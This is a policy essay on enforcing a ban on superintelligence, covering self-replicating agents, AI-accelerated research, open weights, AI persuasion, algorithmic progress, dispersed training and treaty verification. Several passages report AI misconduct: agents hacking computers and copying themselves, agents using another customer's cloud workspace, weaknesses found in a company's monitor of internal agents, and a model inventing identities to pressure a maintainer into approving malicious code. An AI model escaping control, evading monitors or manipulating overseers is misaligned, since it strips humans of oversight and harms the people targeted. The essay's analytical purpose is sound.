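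*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rated the first of these two studies as weak evidence that current systems can replicate and the second as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study had an agent replicate for long against realistic obstacles, such as having to avoid detection and earn enough to cover its own costs.

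Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones do better. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes agents that break into other computers and copy themselves there. It cites the AI Security Institute's replication tests, in which models' success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no agent attempt to replicate spontaneously. Agents have tried to replicate in other controlled tests, but usually because something in the situation prompted them. In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent is running so that researchers can see whether the agent copies itself in response.

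AI systems are quickly gaining this ability, but they have shown an inclination to use it mostly in studies that looked for one. This is only partly reassuring, because a person could instruct a system to use it. The May paper gives equal attention to people who release self-replicating agents on purpose, and it warns that people with few resources may soon be able to do so.

Replicating an existing AI model would not by itself break a ban on superintelligence, because each copy would be no more capable than the original. The copies could do serious harm and be very hard to remove, but they would undermine the ban only if they went on to build a more capable system.

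### What escaped agents would need to train a successor

Escaped agents would need about as many chips as people would to train a new model. A thousand H100s could exceed the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement within a month, but overtaking the best models of late 2026 by the usual methods would take well over 100,000 H100s running for months. Agents could instead train an existing model further on a small unregistered cluster, though the gain might be modest.

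They would also need chips to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs 13 of them, close to the 16-chip limit above which the draft agreement requires registration. One copy can work on many tasks at once, but the chips it occupies are unavailable for training. Smaller models fit on a single chip or a gaming computer, but they are worse at AI research.

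With some important exceptions, chip controls would therefore restrict agents much as they would people. Agents cannot build a chip factory. To buy a thousand chips, they would need about $31 million, a company to take delivery and a building to house them. They might hire people to do this, but those people would leave the same records as any other buyer and could go to prison.

Theft is a bigger problem. A register shows where the chips are but not who is using them, and agents could break into a data centre that its owner had declared honestly. This has already happened on a small scale in the Hugging Face affair, where the agents used a workspace that belonged to another company's customer at a cloud provider. But a training run is much harder to overlook than the use of a workspace. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, renting a thousand chips for a month costs about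 $1.4 million. An owner would probably notice the lost capacity and could then cut the power.

If agents did everything themselves, governments would also lose their informants. No employee would know about the project, so none could report it.

Agents would find it easier to train the successor without escaping, on a cluster that their developer already lets them use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its report of a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used, up to 21 July, to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. A frontier company runs so many experiments that one more might pass unnoticed. Under a ban it would run no large training jobs, so a hidden one would be easier to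 notice, and in this respect agents would be easier to police than they are now.

Existing agents also have no known motive to build a successor. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and building a successor would not have helped them. An agent trying to preserve its own goals might even avoid building one. None of this rules the route out, but no agent has shown the abilities it requires or is known to have pursued that goal.

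### AI help for people who break the ban

By contrast, AI is already useful to people who want to break a ban. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR sent a small team to Anthropic, a leading AI company, for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

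The doubling is uncertain. It comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that merges many benchmarks, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

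Other measurements also show rapid but uneven progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured time horizons, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

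In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. In a November post with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that results varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that serves models to users. People still choose what to investigate and decide which results to believe.

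Most of this evidence comes from companies' own reports, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) explained in a survey from May that this can happen because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were hardly worth doing. They can then work much faster while producing only slightly more value. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, but colleagues at METR disagree.

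METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that difficulty with a controlled experiment. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it didn't compare either model with unaided work. The speed-up is more striking for that reason, since it measures only the gain from one generation of models to a later one.

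#### From faster progress to superintelligence

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by far more. Cotra did not work on the Anthropic assessment. The argument is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but each step is easy to follow.

Progress has two parts, better algorithms (at rate *a*) and more training compute (at rate *c*). If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, then algorithms must now improve at the rate

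2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

This is 3*a* if compute previously contributed as much as algorithms, and 2.5*a* if it contributed half as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour, *L*, and the compute they use for experiments, *E*. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × E)

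With the same compute for experiments, making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much. If better models then speed up the next round by more, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the evidence similarly, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

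Compute is the most likely bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, and that a doubling without a compute shortage disproves the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But Davidson still thinks it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow progress later. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives another reason for caution. It reports faster progress on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

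For a ban, the disagreement about compute matters more than the exact size of the speed-up. Chip controls slow AI systems doing research just as they slow people if the systems still need many chips to run experiments, but the controls become much less effective if sufficiently capable systems can do without most of those experiments.

Cotra's simple model illustrates this. Suppose a covert team has one-fiftieth of a frontier company's researchers and one-hundredth of its chips for experiments. Without AI, it finds better algorithms at √(1/50 × 1/100), or about 1.4%, of the company's pace. If AI multiplies its labour by ten, the figure rises to about 4.5%, which is three times faster but still very slow. The formula may well be inaccurate in conditions so far from those it describes, and a team that only copies published methods does not need to find new ones. But the model suggests that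 AI helps a team short of chips less than it helps the companies where METR and OpenAI measured its effect.

AI help is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, fifty people would spend $30 million in 250 working days, about the price of the thousand chips they would need for a forbidden training run.

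A covert team would also need access to a capable model. The most capable models are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its computers. The developer can see those requests, refuse them, and close the account. Lawmakers could also require the developer to report requests for help with forbidden research. A covert team would therefore be safer using an open-weight model.

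### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up all of these controls. The weights work without any connection to the developer. People may have copied them thousands of times, to private disks in dozens of countries, and no one keeps a list. A government could order websites to remove the weights, which would make them harder for newcomers to find, but existing copies would still work. Deleting 99% of the copies would achieve almost nothing, since anyone who has one of the rest could duplicate it.

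A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but once the developer publishes the weights, others can train the model further until it complies, often with very little compute. So a rule that models must refuse to help with forbidden AI research would work for closed models but not for many open ones.

The effect on a ban depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the gap averaged about three months on its index of capabilities, and a year later it was still a matter of months. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much less capable that makes the open models. If the best closed model manages tasks of 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind manages about 15 hours, and one six months behind about 8.5. An open-weight model at either level could do much of a covert team's programming. The estimate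 is crude because open models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

A ban's start date would set, more or less permanently, how much help violators could get from AI. If a ban stopped new training and new releases on the same day, the open-weight models already released would remain available. If governments waited another year, violators would also have the models released during that year. People could still improve the published models with better tools and small amounts of training.

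Open weights have uses that a strict rule would prevent. Universities study them, companies run them on confidential data, and small countries can use them without depending on a foreign supplier. A ban need not end these uses for models already published. But it would have to stop developers from publishing much stronger models before anyone was sure which were dangerous, because releasing a dangerous model cannot be undone.

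### Changing the minds of voters and officials

AI could also undermine a ban without breaking it, by persuading people to reject it or later repeal it. There is good experimental evidence on persuasion, though none of it concerns bans on AI.

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Almost 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. A month after an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while training with ten times as much compute added only about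 1.6 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a model that argued for one side in a national election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were about 10 points.

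Few people have a settled opinion about a superintelligence ban, so persuasion on it would probably work more as it did on the British issues than as it did on Donald Trump, which is a reason to take the larger effects seriously. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most voters never will. If a campaign reached 5% of the electorate, moved each person by 10 points, and kept 40% of the effect, average opinion would shift by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. That might decide a very close vote, but it would not overturn the 64% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll who wanted superintelligence to wait for proof of safety. The worry is that people now ask chatbots political questions every day, so the share of voters reached could grow from 5% to a large majority without any campaign, and one developer's training choices could tilt the answers that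 many millions of them receive.

A ban could depend on a handful of ministers, committee chairs and inspectors, and a model could prepare a separate argument for each of them. No published experiment has measured how well this works on people who have advisers and professional reasons to be suspicious, but one incident suggests that a model might try to pressure them. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of a test by the AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer's role was a little like an inspector's, with the power to approve or refuse. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

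In the persuasion experiments, however, researchers told the models what to argue for. No one has caught an AI system campaigning against its own regulation unasked. Companies that would lose money under a ban have a motive to use AI to campaign against it, and the ban's supporters have a motive to use AI as well. For now, AI persuasion is a new tool for lobbyists, and election law, disclosure rules and ordinary scepticism apply to it as they do to older tools.

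## How better algorithms and dispersed training would weaken a ban

A law that limits training compute has to set a specific threshold, such as the 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. But the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Developers could eventually build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent while staying within it.

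If a dangerous system now takes C operations to train, the limit is L, and better methods halve the requirement every h months, the system comes within the limit after

h × log₂(C / L) months

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 10²⁷ and L is 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of 1,000, and ten halvings close it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes 80 months, or nearly seven years, at one halving every eight months, and 40 months at one every four. Nobody knows the real value of C for a superintelligence. If it were 10³⁰, closing the gap would take twenty halvings, and both times would double.

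The ban would weaken well before the gap closed. With today's methods, training the system in the example would take about 290,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. After the compute needed had halved five times, it would still be thirty times the legal limit, but about 9,000 chips could do the training in the same time.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Each tenfold cut would offset about 3.3 halvings, which is 27 months of progress at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. They could not do this many times, though, because two cuts would bring the limit down to 10²² and make many ordinary research projects illegal.

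### How fast training methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises the gain in efficiency as about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

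Several later estimates were close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three halving times of between six and eight months. One is based on a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency rises about fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at four- to fivefold a year in two families of Meta's models, but with margins of error from no gain to tenfold.

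The margins are wide because researchers infer progress from finished models, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency rises by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

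Ho also concedes a serious objection to the 2024 estimate. Its statistical model wrongly assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Even so, Ho's best guess has risen to about tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

#### Whether the gains carry over to small runs

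A ban would hold training runs at a fixed size, but all these estimates come from a period when the largest runs were growing several-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether that growth affects the estimates. They trained small models with modern improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements were minor, each saving less than half the compute.

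The main exception was the transformer, the 2017 design that almost all current language models use. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard and a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much as the transformer. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

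If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from two old ones, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. But the experiments were tiny, and Ho, who gives the argument considerable weight, points out that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the same study to estimate efficiency gains at a fixed training-run size. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain came from the transformer, so progress would be much slower in a period without a comparable discovery.

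Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found even slower progress. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued much the same from experience, without detailed evidence.

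These estimates imply very different lifetimes for the limit in the example:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3 years (10 to 1.8) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run, as compute grew | 2.8× | 6.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, as compute grew | 2.1× | 9.3 years |
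| Forethought | Main training run, fixed at 10¹⁸ operations | 1.9× | 10.8 years |
| Patel and Han | Main training run, at up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57× | 15 years |

The last two rows come closest to conditions under a ban, but they probably overstate how long the limit would last. They describe runs at least 100,000 times smaller than the draft agreement allows, and if savings grow with scale, developers working near the limit would gain more than these rows suggest. The rows also leave out the later stages of training, where much of the progress since 2024 has occurred. A government would be unwise to count on the limit lasting more than a few years without revision, since expecting fifteen years and getting three is a much worse mistake than the reverse.

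### What a ban would do to the pace

A ban would slow the improvement of algorithms, partly by stopping large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look poor at small scale but good at large scale. Suppose the compute saved by a new method doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. A company training with 10²⁷ operations might get a 16-fold saving, while one limited to 10²⁴ would get only a twofold saving and might not think the method worth pursuing.

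Small experiments would still produce many innovations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out around half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimate counts all innovations equally, so the half that took more compute may include most of the valuable ones.

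Better training data is another reason to doubt that a compute limit would hold back progress for long. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, observes that automated researchers could simply try out many improvements to training data. Ho adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

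Developers can also cut compute by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Under a ban, distillation could let developers reproduce the abilities of existing models with much less compute. It threatens a ban on superintelligence less directly, because nobody has a superintelligent model to copy.

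The least predictable factor is another discovery on the scale of the transformer. A compute limit could work for years and then become mostly ineffective within months of a single paper, a possibility that averages such as "one halving every eight months" don't show.

### Training spread over many sites

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, and a separate line of research makes it less important to perform them all in one place.

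Chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections after every batch of data, which is hard over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a typical home connection, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. In dispersed training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how the weights have changed. Another approach gives each site only part of the model.

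Large companies already split training runs across their own data centres, and have trained several frontier models this way, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). They do this because it is easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches such a run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Splitting runs this way would complicate enforcement only a little, because each site would still be an enormous building with a known owner.

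Training runs over the ordinary internet, with many independent participants, depart further from standard practice. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded each participant's contribution. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. It did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text.

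Lidin and colleagues called their training run the largest of its kind in March 2026, though Epoch AI's range for earlier runs reaches 6 × 10²³ operations. A later project involved a bigger model but far less compute. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that a model with 100 billion weights was trained on 48 chips in five American data centres. The company stopped because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations. This shows that the method can run at this size, but the model was far from finished.

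Amassing enough chips is the main obstacle to larger dispersed training runs. At the end of 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found had about 1/300 of the computing power of a frontier data centre. Dispersion also wastes compute. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as one in a single data centre. Each participant in the Covenant run also had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour.

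Epoch AI nevertheless found that the largest dispersed runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. It doubts that dispersed runs will catch up with the frontier this decade, but they could exceed a ban's limit without doing so. The Covenant run already used about half the computation that the draft agreement would allow. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twenty times the draft's limit.

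These projects have grown while joining them was legal. They recruit and pay participants openly, and investors would be much less willing to fund a network whose purpose was illegal. Spreading a run over many sites would not make it lawful, since a compute threshold applies to the total compute used.

Dispersed training weakens some safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training worked with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so slow connections between chips would be less of an obstacle. A network without a central operator also has no single point where authorities could shut it down. The same study warns that if dispersed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. That worry is reasonable for methods that look for large buildings, but it applies less to a register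 of chips, because a dispersed run needs at least as many chips as a centralised one.

### Restricting the research itself

Because better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute, some supporters of a ban also want to restrict research into them. In *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the 2017 transformer paper made today's language models practical, and warn that another such paper might let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware. Governments would then, they write, need far more oppressive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement includes research restrictions for the same reason, though they admit, in a passage Forethought quotes, that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

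In June 2026 Scher published a catalogue of 28 ways to check or support compliance with such restrictions. The catalogue leaves open exactly which research to forbid. Its methods work best on organisations and chips that inspectors already know about:

| Activity | Possible checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research at known AI companies | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance registration of plans, monitoring software on work devices | The reviewing software may make mistakes or be open to manipulation, and it is hard to predict what a study will lead to |
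| Experiments on registered chips | Reviewing training code for new methods; classifying jobs by power and memory use | No coverage of unregistered chips |
| Research done by AI models | Screening prompts and outputs; allowing only approved models to run | No test can reliably show that a model is incapable of research |
| Improvements to training data | Logging the data and reviewing it | A forbidden improvement is hard to define, and the tools for proving what data a model saw are not ready |

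Reviewing training code is one of the more promising checks. A better algorithm discovered on a few private chips would have limited use if inspectors allowed only approved methods on the large clusters needed to get its full benefit. Scher also favours paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

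The scheme is weakest against small-scale research. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and half the innovations in Barnett's estimate needed no more computing power than that. Automating the research would weaken the scheme further by removing the human experts whom inspectors could interview.

Scher guesses informally that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of the previous level. In Cotra's simple model, progress depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, so if labour fell to 10% and compute stayed the same, progress would run at √0.1, or 32%, of its old pace. Halvings would come every 25 months instead of every eight, and the illustrative gap would take 21 years to close instead of under seven. But if AI made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, the delay would disappear.

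#### Freedom of research and the policing of ideas

One objection is that the measures Scher lists would restrict scientific freedom. They include reviewing papers before publication, requiring researchers to work in secure rooms without their own phones, and giving them polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. A government could use such powers against political opponents or inconvenient science, and Scher warns of repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research.

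A broad research ban could also slow safety work, because making AI controllable involves training models and inventing training methods, just as making it more powerful does. The ban could therefore delay the research that would allow it to be lifted. It might even cover studies like those of Gundlach and colleagues, which help governments set the limit.

Scher responds by proposing less intrusive methods and additional safeguards. Paying informants threatens few people's freedom. Software could screen code and pass only suspicious cases to a human, and an international judge could approve searches. If AI systems come to do most of the research, inspectors could watch them closely with fewer legal and moral objections than watching people would raise.

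Scher also cites the precedent of American law, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, whoever produces it. That rule has not always worked. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. AI methods would probably be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, which were secret from the start, because researchers have published AI methods openly for decades.

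Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms "in the privacy of their own minds", and that some might share results underground. But they argue that a ban does not have to be perfect. They expect that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that the police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage.

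The 99.9% is a guess, and the uranium comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because enriching uranium takes rare material and conspicuous equipment, while an algorithm can fit in an email. If one published paper is enough to change the field, the remaining 0.1% matters a great deal. The argument about money is stronger. AI research advances quickly because companies spend billions of dollars and hire thousands of people to do it, and a law could end that without anyone having to know what researchers are thinking.

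How far a ban needs to restrict research depends on the dispute about scale. Forethought argues that if most gains appear only in large runs, a firm cap on compute would hold for longer than its designers feared, and the case for banning research is weaker. The same reasoning counts against *AI 2040*, which proposes letting the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs would make good new methods easy to notice. A government that already capped compute could reasonably begin by restricting research at the leading companies and on large clusters, where checks work best, and leave small academic experiments alone unless efficiency at that scale started to rise quickly.

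## Covert projects and countries that refuse to join

Inspectors can visit a cluster or review its training code only where a government lets them in. Most critics who call a ban unenforceable are thinking of people the inspectors can't reach. A company might move abroad, a government might never accept the ban, or a government might sign the treaty and cheat. Each case needs a different remedy, because only a government that cheats has to keep the work secret.

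### Leaving, refusing and cheating

A company that moves to a country without a ban breaks no law there. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour predict that if the United States only banned new data centres at home, its companies would build them in places like the United Arab Emirates. But a frontier company would find it hard to leave quietly or against its home government's will. It needs tens of thousands of chips and several hundred specialists, and governments can restrict the movement of both. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips, and American engineers stopped work at Chinese plants within days. A similar rule could apply to AI researchers. The move would be obvious, so the remaining problem would be dealing with the government that took the company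 in.

That government may not have broken any promise, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not prohibit them from building nuclear weapons. Governments may also hesitate to join early because they would give up something their rivals keep. Leahy and Alfour propose an agreement whose restrictions begin only once enough states have joined, so that no state has to restrict itself before the others do.

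The number of states a treaty needs depends mainly on the supply of advanced chips. The United States and China have nearly all the leading AI companies, and the supply chain for the best chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If all five cooperated, most other countries would be unable to train a frontier model even if they refused to join. If either the United States or China stayed out, the treaty would fail at its main purpose.

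A state that signs a ban and cheats is a harder problem than one that openly refuses to join. Its rivals have stopped their own work, so it gains more by continuing, and it learns what inspectors look for by being inspected.

### How states could check each other

The most comprehensive study of this problem is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, which Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. It distinguishes checks that a state can carry out alone, such as satellite photography and spying, from those that need the other side's help. Spying can reveal an undeclared building, but a state can't reliably monitor what every chip in a rival's data centres is calculating without the rival's cooperation.

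Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard for themselves. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Their verdicts vary a good deal by type of agreement:

| Agreement | Can states verify it now (2025)? | After five years of serious effort? |
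|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and answering computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A ban on superintelligence is mostly a rule about what data centres compute, and states could not yet verify compliance with such a rule. This seems to conflict with Scher and colleagues' judgement that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, especially as Scher also contributed to the Oxford study by Harack and colleagues. The difference is largely in how much computing the rules are meant to leave undisturbed. Harack and colleagues want a state to be able to keep running sensitive work and prove that it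 follows the rules without revealing that work. The draft agreement lets inspectors live in the data centre. If they are still unsure what the chips are doing, they can order them switched off, which is much easier to confirm.

Harack and colleagues' own solution relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but if someone later presents altered data, the strings will not match. With checking devices in the network, the process would go roughly like this:

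1. Devices on the data centre's network calculate commitments for the traffic between chips, including code and weights, and pass the strings to the other country.
2. The operator later sends the original data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the strings to confirm that the data are genuine.
4. They test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

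The method can verify only chips that are connected to the checking devices, so it would miss chips in an undeclared warehouse. Inspectors would also have to make sure that operators had not added hidden cables to bypass the devices.

How long this would take depends on where the checking hardware goes. Engineers might need only several months of focused work to design and install devices outside the AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. These devices do not need the most advanced circuits, so rival countries could manufacture them together in an older factory. New features inside the AI chips would take several years to design and spread. They would also be harder to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished state-of-the-art chip without destroying it. Some existing chips already have confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have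 both reviewed on data they keep secret from each other. A full checking system would take a few years.

The other main assessment, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025), is more cautious. It lists several things that outsiders could check at the time or soon after, including how much compute a developer has, how the developer divides it between training and inference, where the chips are, and where the training data came from. But it expresses doubt that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount. Engineers could fit power meters and bandwidth monitors to existing equipment, but these would show how hard the chips were working and little about what they were computing.

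Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed on whether built-in hardware checks between states are feasible. The most optimistic thought the checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production, and the most pessimistic thought them impossible. Given this disagreement, a government should not sign a treaty that depends on such hardware until somebody has built it and a hostile team has tried to break it. Tens of millions of dollars is very little compared with what companies spend on a single data centre, so even governments that dislike the idea of a ban have a strong reason to find out whether the hardware works.

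### Smuggled chips and hidden data centres

Much of the evidence on how well people can hide AI chips comes from US export controls on China. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. That December, US prosecutors announced that they had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips, enough to buy about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

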